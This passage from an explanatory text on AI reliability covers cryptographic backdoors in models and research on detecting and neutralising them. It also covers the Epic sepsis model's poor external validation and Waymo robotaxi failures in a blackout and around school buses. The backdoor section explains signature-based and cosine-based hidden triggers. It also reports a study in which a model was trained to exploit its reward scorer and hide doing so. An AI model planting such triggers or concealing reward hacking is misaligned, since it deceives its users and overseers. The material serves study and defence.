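Checksums and signatures also work for model files. A hospital can use them to check that its copy of a model is identical to the one the developer released, but not that the model behaves well. Whoever trained the model could have added a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An outsider might also have created one by planting material in the training data.

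Testing at random is unlikely to find a trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Trying them all at a million a second would take about four years, and the tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. The paper considers a customer, such as a bank, that pays a company to train a model to approve or refuse loans.

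One of their methods uses digital signatures. The dishonest company adds a component that treats small details of an application, such as the last digits of some numbers, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. The company has the private key, so it can slightly alter any application to get it approved. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered model and the original disagree.

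This method works for any model, but it is undetectable only if the tester can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component. The paper gives another method that is undetectable even to a customer who has all the weights and the training data.

This method applies to a simple type of model that adds up many cosines. Each cosine depends on the input and on random numbers chosen before training, and training adjusts only how much each cosine counts. The model outputs yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. The dishonest company chooses the random numbers so that adding a secret pattern to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine (cos 60° is 0.5 and cos 240° is −0.5), so a total of 2.3 becomes roughly −2.3 and the output changes from yes to no.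 The company then trains the model honestly on the customer's data.

To find the backdoor, the customer would have to distinguish the company's numbers from truly random ones. Doing so would solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve, even on a quantum computer. Formally, for any efficient test,

|P(alarm | backdoored model) − P(alarm | honest model)|

is negligible: as the size n of the secret grows, it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every fixed c. A test that caught 90% of these backdoored models would therefore also raise a false alarm on about 90% of honest ones.

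The result assumes that the company controls the training and that the underlying problems are as hard as cryptographers think. The proof for customers with full access to the weights covers certain simple networks, not today's language models. It also requires the company to choose the random numbers, so a customer could block this method by supplying them and verifying that the company used them. Someone who caught the company using the backdoor and had both the original and altered inputs could find the secret pattern by comparing them. The theorem shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist, and other backdoors may be detectable.

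### What detection research can find

Backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning can leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for these traces in language models. Models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its fine-tuning data, then tries pieces of these fragments as possible triggers. When it finds a real trigger, the trigger's tokens interact mostly with one another inside the model, and the model often becomes unusually certain about what to write next.

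The researchers recovered working triggers from models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, without knowing what the triggers were or what they did. But the scanner needs access to the weights, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code in many different ways is harder to recognise. The tests used backdoors planted for research, and a real attacker who knew how the scanner worked could try to avoid leaving the traces it looks for.

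People can find some hidden behaviour too. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This shows how much access can matter, although the behaviour was probably easier to find than a backdoor because it was a general tendency and didn't depend on a secret trigger.

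Users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, such as a fixed price per kilogram. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user chooses r at random, asks the model for the answers at x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first, so the model never receives x itself, which an attacker may have altered. Neither input is likely to contain the trigger, and repeating the process with other random values makes an error even less likely. The paper extends this to some more complicated rules, but the user must know what kind of rule the correct answers follow, and nobody knows of such a rule for answering questions in English.

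## A sepsis alarm that did worse outside its developer's tests

Even if nobody tampers with a model, it may work less well in one place than in the places where its developer tested it. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on patients at their hospital, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about seven out of eight alerts were false.

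### How the alarm works

Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for keeping medical records, released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model uses demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures from a patient's record, according to *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019).

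Epic fitted the model to data from three health systems using logistic regression. This method multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts the total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). If a patient's total is −3, the probability is about 5%. An abnormal test result that adds 1 to the total raises the probability to about 12%.

The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan tests, in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's hospital set its alert threshold at 6. Epic recommended one between 5 and 8, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

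### What the Michigan test found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's documents and other data it had reported gave AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

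At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of them involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. All but 183 of the 843 patients had received antibiotics promptly anyway, so the alerts could have sped up treatment in at most about one of every 38 flagged stays.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that their threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which caught only a third of the sepsis cases, would have caught even fewer. The AUC would not have changed, because it measures how well the scores rank patients, whatever the threshold.

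The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers an imprecise guide to who has sepsis, though he says its analysis was not wrong. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that he also objected to Epic dating the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned from a stand-in label, like the hospital risk score trained on spending.

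### Why most of the alerts were false

Even a fairly low false positive rate produces many false alarms when few patients have the condition. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A model that detects 33% of them raises 23 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 17% of the other 930 patients, it raises 158 false alerts, so about 13% of its 181 alerts are correct. Michigan's exact counts give 12%, and the difference comes from rounding the rates used here.

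Rearranging Chouldechova's equation for the false positive rate gives the share of alerts that are correct as v = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f], where p is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate.

Better detection alone would not have made the alerts much more reliable. If the model had caught all 70 sepsis cases with the same false positive rate, 31% of its alerts would have been correct. Reducing the false positive rate to 2.5% would have made half the alerts correct, even if the model still missed two-thirds of cases. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% of alerts being correct might be a reasonable target. At Michigan's base rate and detection rate, reaching that target would require a false positive rate of about 1.7%, a tenth of the actual rate.

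False alarms take staff away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. They can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to alerts because so many are wrong.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. These orders enter the record from which the model calculates its score. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the second Michigan study, says in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she and her colleagues suspect some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. This is a form of label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs.

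Leakage can make a useless model look accurate. Suppose a model's only input is whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. If doctors order them for 80% of patients who turn out to have sepsis and 10% of the others, the model's AUC is 0.85, but it flags only patients whose doctors have already ordered antibiotics.

Kamran and colleagues tested for this by changing which of the Epic model's predictions they counted. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to a chosen point.

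| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases detected | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any order that suggested a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the relevant tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria for a formal diagnosis.

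Counting predictions made after the diagnosis raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.87, a larger difference than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's in 2021. Because the same model can get very different scores on the same patients, a lower score in a new hospital does not by itself prove that the patients there are harder to assess.

Leakage probably accounts for less than half of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Any model also has less to work with early in a stay, when the record contains fewer measurements. To estimate this effect, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no input from doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the Epic model had lost the same 0.09, its AUC would have been 0.53 rather than 0.47.

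Even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, an alert can help if it gets the patient treated sooner. ContagionLive's *Prospective real-world study finds Epic sepsis model speeds antibiotics* describes a 2019 trial that randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at one hospital to have their alerts shown to staff or silenced. Patients whose alerts were shown got antibiotics sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not reduce the time to antibiotics, so the benefit may depend on how a hospital uses the alerts.

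### More alerts for fewer patients

In the spring of 2020, nurses at a Michigan hospital reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the hospital switched the alerts off within about a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found a similar rise elsewhere. They compared alerts and patient numbers three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The hospitals' combined daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

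Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. If they had lost only patients who were not setting off alerts, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The actual share was 21%, so more patients must also have been ill enough to set off the alarm.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were false. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024), which argues for repeated testing of medical AI, describes the episode as a change in predictive performance. However, Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. Even a correct alert could be of little use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

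### Three kinds of shift, and what can correct them

Distribution shift can change how common particular patient inputs are, how common sepsis is, or how likely sepsis is for a patient with given inputs.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but patients with the same inputs have the same risk as before. Cancelling planned operations causes covariate shift if it removes healthier patients without changing anyone's risk. A developer can correct for the shift by weighting each old labelled case by P_new(x)/P_old(x). If people over 80 make up 10% of the old cases and 30% of the new hospital's patients, each old case over 80 counts three times. The developer can use the weighted cases to retrain the model or to estimate its error rate in the new hospital. Reweighting requires the new patients' inputs but not their outcomes. It fails for patients unlike any in the old data, such as COVID-19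 patients if the old records are from 2018.

In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with sepsis still have the same range of inputs as before, and so do patients without it. The ranking can then stay as it is, but the probabilities need recalibration. If the base rate changes from p to p′, each patient's odds of sepsis are multiplied by

[p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)].

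For example, a patient whose risk is 10% in a hospital where 7% of patients get sepsis would have a risk of about 2.9% in a hospital where only 2% do.

A hospital can estimate the new base rate of sepsis, p′, without labels if the detection rate, d, and the false positive rate, f, have stayed the same. The share of patients flagged is q = p′d + (1 − p′)f, so p′ = (q − f)/(d − f). This works badly for a weak model. With a detection rate of 33% and a false positive rate of 17%, each extra percentage point of alerts raises the estimated base rate by about six points, so a small error in either rate would cause a large error in the estimate.

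In concept shift, the same inputs come to indicate a different risk. If a hospital starts ordering lactate tests for everyone with COVID-19, a lactate order is no longer a sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. The risk can change while the inputs look the same, so the hospital generally needs new labels showing which recent patients had sepsis. A modest number of labels may be enough to recalibrate the scores if they still rank patients well. If the ranking has deteriorated, the developer has to retrain the model, which usually takes many more labels.

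In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues trained models on public hospital records to imitate commercial sepsis tools. One model used the same kinds of input as Epic's, and its AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so adjusting the probabilities without changing the ranking could not have reversed the fall. But the fall does not prove concept shift, since a model's AUC can also drop when the patients who are easiest to classify go elsewhere.

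These shifts often occur together. The pandemic changed which patients were in hospital, probably changed how many had sepsis, and introduced a disease that was not in the model's training data. A hospital that corrects for only one of these changes may still get wrong risk estimates.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The table shows how it performed when the researchers set the threshold in each system to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

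| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | False positive rate | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

In each health system, the new version did better than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At Michigan, the new version detected 60% of sepsis cases, up from 33% for the old version in 2021, with the same 17% false positive rate. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different kinds of visits.

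MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the lowest false positive rate, but a smaller share of alerts were correct there than at Oregon or Emory because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds also differed so much that one hospital's setting could be badly wrong for another.

The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it detected, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system. The results exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. This exclusion removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

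Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a version trained on local records at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. Of 198,494 visits, 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% involved sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions was used, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Many of the other patients had gone home from the emergency department and were easy to recognise as low-risk. A hospital that compared its own result for admitted patients with the overall figure might wrongly conclude that the model had failed there.

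The results also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model once per patient or hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at the Tufts Medicine hospitals. When they used one high score per patient, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what staff experience on the ward. The study is a preprint from one health system, and local tuning would probably improve both results.

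Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff, as Wong and colleagues recommend in their 2026 study. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing for eight hours after each alert, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often suppressed a later warning that would have been correct.

### Checking the alarm after installation

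By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to figures Epic gave the researchers. More than 100 organisations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them internally.

Hospitals can test a model safely by running it silently, so that it calculates scores for real patients but staff don't see them. Mass General Brigham and Tufts did this. The four health systems in Wong's 2026 study could not run both versions silently at once because their staff relied on the alerts, so they switched to the new version and kept calculating the old scores in the background for comparison.

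Once staff can see the alerts, measuring accuracy becomes harder. The 2026 study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a borderline patient, the patient may be recorded as having sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. An alert that leads to early treatment can also prevent the organ damage that would have confirmed sepsis, and the alert then counts as false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in how common recorded sepsis was after the switch. This is reassuring but does not rule out the problem, since the two effects could partly cancel out.

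Counting alerts is quicker because it needs no labels, and a sudden rise is a reason to investigate. But the count can't show whether the extra alerts are correct, and it may stay the same while the model gets worse. To look for a decline in accuracy, Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for every week of their roughly five-and-a-half-month test and found no drift.

Small hospitals would find this much harder. Mass General Brigham recorded about 243 sepsis cases a week. If a model detects 60% of them, its weekly detection rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a ten-point drop would be fairly easy to notice. The group's two smallest hospitals together had only about four cases a week, so they would need more than a year to collect as many cases as the whole group sees in a week. By then the patients, the staff's habits or the software could have changed again.

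## Robotaxis in a blackout and behind school buses

A sepsis alarm only advises a doctor, but the software in a robotaxi, a taxi without a driver, acts on its own predictions. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has about 3,000 robotaxis in American cities. In December 2025, hundreds of them stalled in San Francisco during a power cut, many at dark traffic lights. In Austin and Atlanta that autumn and winter, Waymo cars drove past school buses that were letting children on or off, when they should have stopped.

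### From detecting an object to steering around it

A driverless car repeats the same sequence of calculations many times a second. Perception software uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to locate objects and classify them as cars, pedestrians, cyclists and so on. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning software chooses a path and a speed. An error at any step carries over into the next.

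Prediction depends heavily on past positions, because a pedestrian's present position alone doesn't show whether she is moving. If she was 5 metres from the car's path a second ago and is 3.6 metres from it now, she is walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second and will reach it in about 2.6 seconds.

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away, about four times the distance it needed for an emergency stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her past movement. As a result, it predicted most of the time that she would stay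 where she was, and once that she would ride along her lane.

The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently, and it relied on the human operator to step in. The operator had been looking at her phone, and investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's safety practices.

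### Stopped at dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Some traffic signals had gone dark by noon, and according to Waymo, its cars drove through those intersections for several hours without notable trouble. Around 5 p.m., the cars began sending Waymo's remote staff far more requests for help than usual.

The cars' perception software had recognised the dark signals, and the cars had a sensible rule for them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car sometimes requests confirmation from staff and waits for an answer before crossing. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller outages. On December 20, the cars crossed more than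 7,000 dark signals, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). San Francisco told state regulators that its records could not give a complete picture, so the full effect may have been larger.

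City officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA and KQED probably misread these stoppages as more than 1,500 separate cars. Jacobs puts the whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800 in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Many cars must therefore have stalled more than once.

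The number of requests may not have been the only problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts suspected a loss of mobile phone service, and Lightsource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout* quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the outage's effect on local connectivity delayed some answers. Waymo's later explanations focus on the surge in requests. The cause matters for the remedy, because adding staff would not fix delays caused by lost connections.

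### How one event disables a fleet

Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average, eight cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 need it at once only about 0.01% of the time, so 20 remote workers would almost always be enough. But a blackout puts hundreds of cars with the same software in the same unusual situation, and they all send their requests to the same staff. If the 20 workers spend a minute on each request and 40 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to stop will wait ten minutes for an answer.

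Stalled robotaxis also add to the traffic that other robotaxis have trouble navigating. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. This is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

Waymo said in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for its roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and could add more when demand rose. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should have foreseen it because California loses power all the time.

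Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights less hesitantly. Fewer confirmation requests shorten the queues but also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo also revised its emergency procedures and said it had improved staffing for major incidents. At the hearing, it would not commit to linking the fire department's "avoid the area" notices to its cars' software, as the department had proposed, or say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

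Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, this time because they had run out of charge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that another car caught fire after driving over a lit firework. The fix for dark signals could not have prevented either problem.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Developers often program driverless cars to stop and request help when the software is uncertain. Whether this is wise depends on how long help will take. Let p be the chance that a car causes a crash if it crosses without confirmation, C the harm from that crash, w the harm per minute from blocking the road, and t the expected wait in minutes. Crossing does less harm on average than waiting if

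pC < wt.

On a normal day, t is a few seconds, so waiting makes sense. In the blackout, t rose to many minutes, and w also rose because fire trucks and ambulances needed the roads. Waiting could therefore become more dangerous than crossing, even if crossing was no safer than before. A rule of always waiting for an answer doesn't account for either change.

A robotaxi can also do harm by moving when it should stay still. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so it moved off with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still after a similar crash. Regulators withdrew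 Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed its robotaxi service, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

The rule to pull over after a minor side impact was reasonable because it clears the road, but the software had misclassified the collision. Fallback rules usually take over when a car is damaged or its surroundings are unusual, which is also when the car's perception is most likely to be wrong.

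### Driving past school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars usually stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on while the signals were still active. The main account of the cause is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

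| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet gets it in mid-September. |
| September 22 | In the first failure that Waymo traced to the change, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it. |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix. |
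| November 5–17 | The fix reaches every affected car. |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering the software in 3,067 cars. |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a bus after a remote worker gives a wrong answer. |
| November 9, 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked. |

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This rule was older than the August software and had not caused the problem before. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. As with the token-selection fault in Claude, a change in one part of the system exposed a weakness in another. Testing only the accuracy of predictions might not have revealed the weakness, because the failure depended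 on what the planning software did with a particular prediction.

The fix stopped the software from ranking this rule above the duty to stay still for a school bus. It cannot have addressed every failure. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, but by December 1 the Austin school district alone had counted 20 since the start of the school year, the latest of them after the fix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). At least eight must have had some other cause, or one Waymo had not identified. The district also provided seven buses for a four-hour test with Waymo's cars in a parking lot, and one of its officials said two or three more violations followed.

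*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the failure on January 12, which involved a remote worker. The car was travelling towards the bus and was the first vehicle to stop for it. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding and the stop arms were still out. The human check, which had been too slow in the blackout, was quick this time but wrong, and it overrode the car's correct decision to stop.

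Five vehicles with human drivers also passed that bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and notes that Austin once recorded more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported about two dozen Waymo violations there by late January, or 0.24% of 10,000. But a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. If Waymo's cars made up only 0.1% of those encounters, for example, their violation rate would have been at least twice the human rate.

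The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students, and says the company refused. Waymo did restrict its service for other faults. NHTSA's 2026 recall notices describe software that could let a car drive into standing water or a closed freeway construction zone. Waymo tightened its weather limits and restricted freeway driving while it worked on permanent fixes. Such limits cost the company business, but they protect people from a fault before engineers fully understand it.

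NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 cars. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency says most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and the number of citations also depends on how many buses have cameras and how often police act on the recordings.

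### Comparing crashes with those of human drivers

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. It told KQED that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. It also claims a fivefold reduction in injury crashes across its cities and a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo described the method behind such comparisons in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, using data from 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted the cars' crashes regardless of fault. For the human rate, they divided police-reported crashes by estimates of how far people drove in the same areas. They excluded freeways and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or worse was 85% lower than the human rate, but there were so few of these crashes that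 the 95% interval ran from 39% to 99%.

Waymo employees did this analysis, and it depends on uncertain estimates of human mileage and unreported crashes. But moderate errors in these estimates could not explain the whole difference. If the human injury rate were half the estimate, a fivefold advantage would still be 2.5-fold. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller.

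Crash rates also leave out some of the harm, such as the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in San Francisco and the cars that passed school buses without hitting anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found further disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Even a single crash can be hard to compare with human driving. On January 23, 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo claims that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). This may show that the software reacts faster than a person, but a careful driver might already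 have been going more slowly. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

### How many miles would show that the cars are safe

Deaths are much harder to assess than injuries because they are rarer. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is exp(−λn). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for λ gives a 95% upper confidence limit of ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. For a fleet with no fatal crashes in 100 million miles, that limit is about three per 100 million miles.

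The US rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated 275 million miles in 2016, using a slightly lower human rate. The table shows how the distance grows if deaths occur or if a company wants to prove a larger advantage.

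| Deaths recorded | Miles to show a rate no higher than the human one | Miles to show a rate at least 80% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 1.25 billion |
| 1 | 395 million | 2.0 billion |
| 2 | 525 million | 2.6 billion |

These figures use the national rate for all roads. If the human rate on the streets that robotaxis use were half the national rate, every distance in the table would double. A fair comparison must also count deaths that were not the robotaxi's fault, since the human rate includes such deaths.

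The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, a fleet needs more than two years to cover 250 million miles, but Waymo replaces its software every few weeks or months. The version with the school bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks before the fix began, or roughly 14 million miles at that pace. Even with no deaths, those miles alone could rule out only a rate above 21 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the national figure. Earlier versions' records are still relevant because they share much of the same code, but the 100 million miles driven before August 2025 could not reveal a fault that Waymo introduced later.

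The formula also assumes that one crash does not make another more likely. This is roughly true of ordinary collisions, but not when one event affects hundreds of cars at once. Waymo's long record came almost entirely from days when the traffic lights worked. Koopman argues that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. More miles of ordinary driving cannot provide that proof, so Waymo would need to simulate the loss of signals, roads and phone service together, and rehearse with its remote staff and the city's emergency crews.

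## Language models that guess when they do not know

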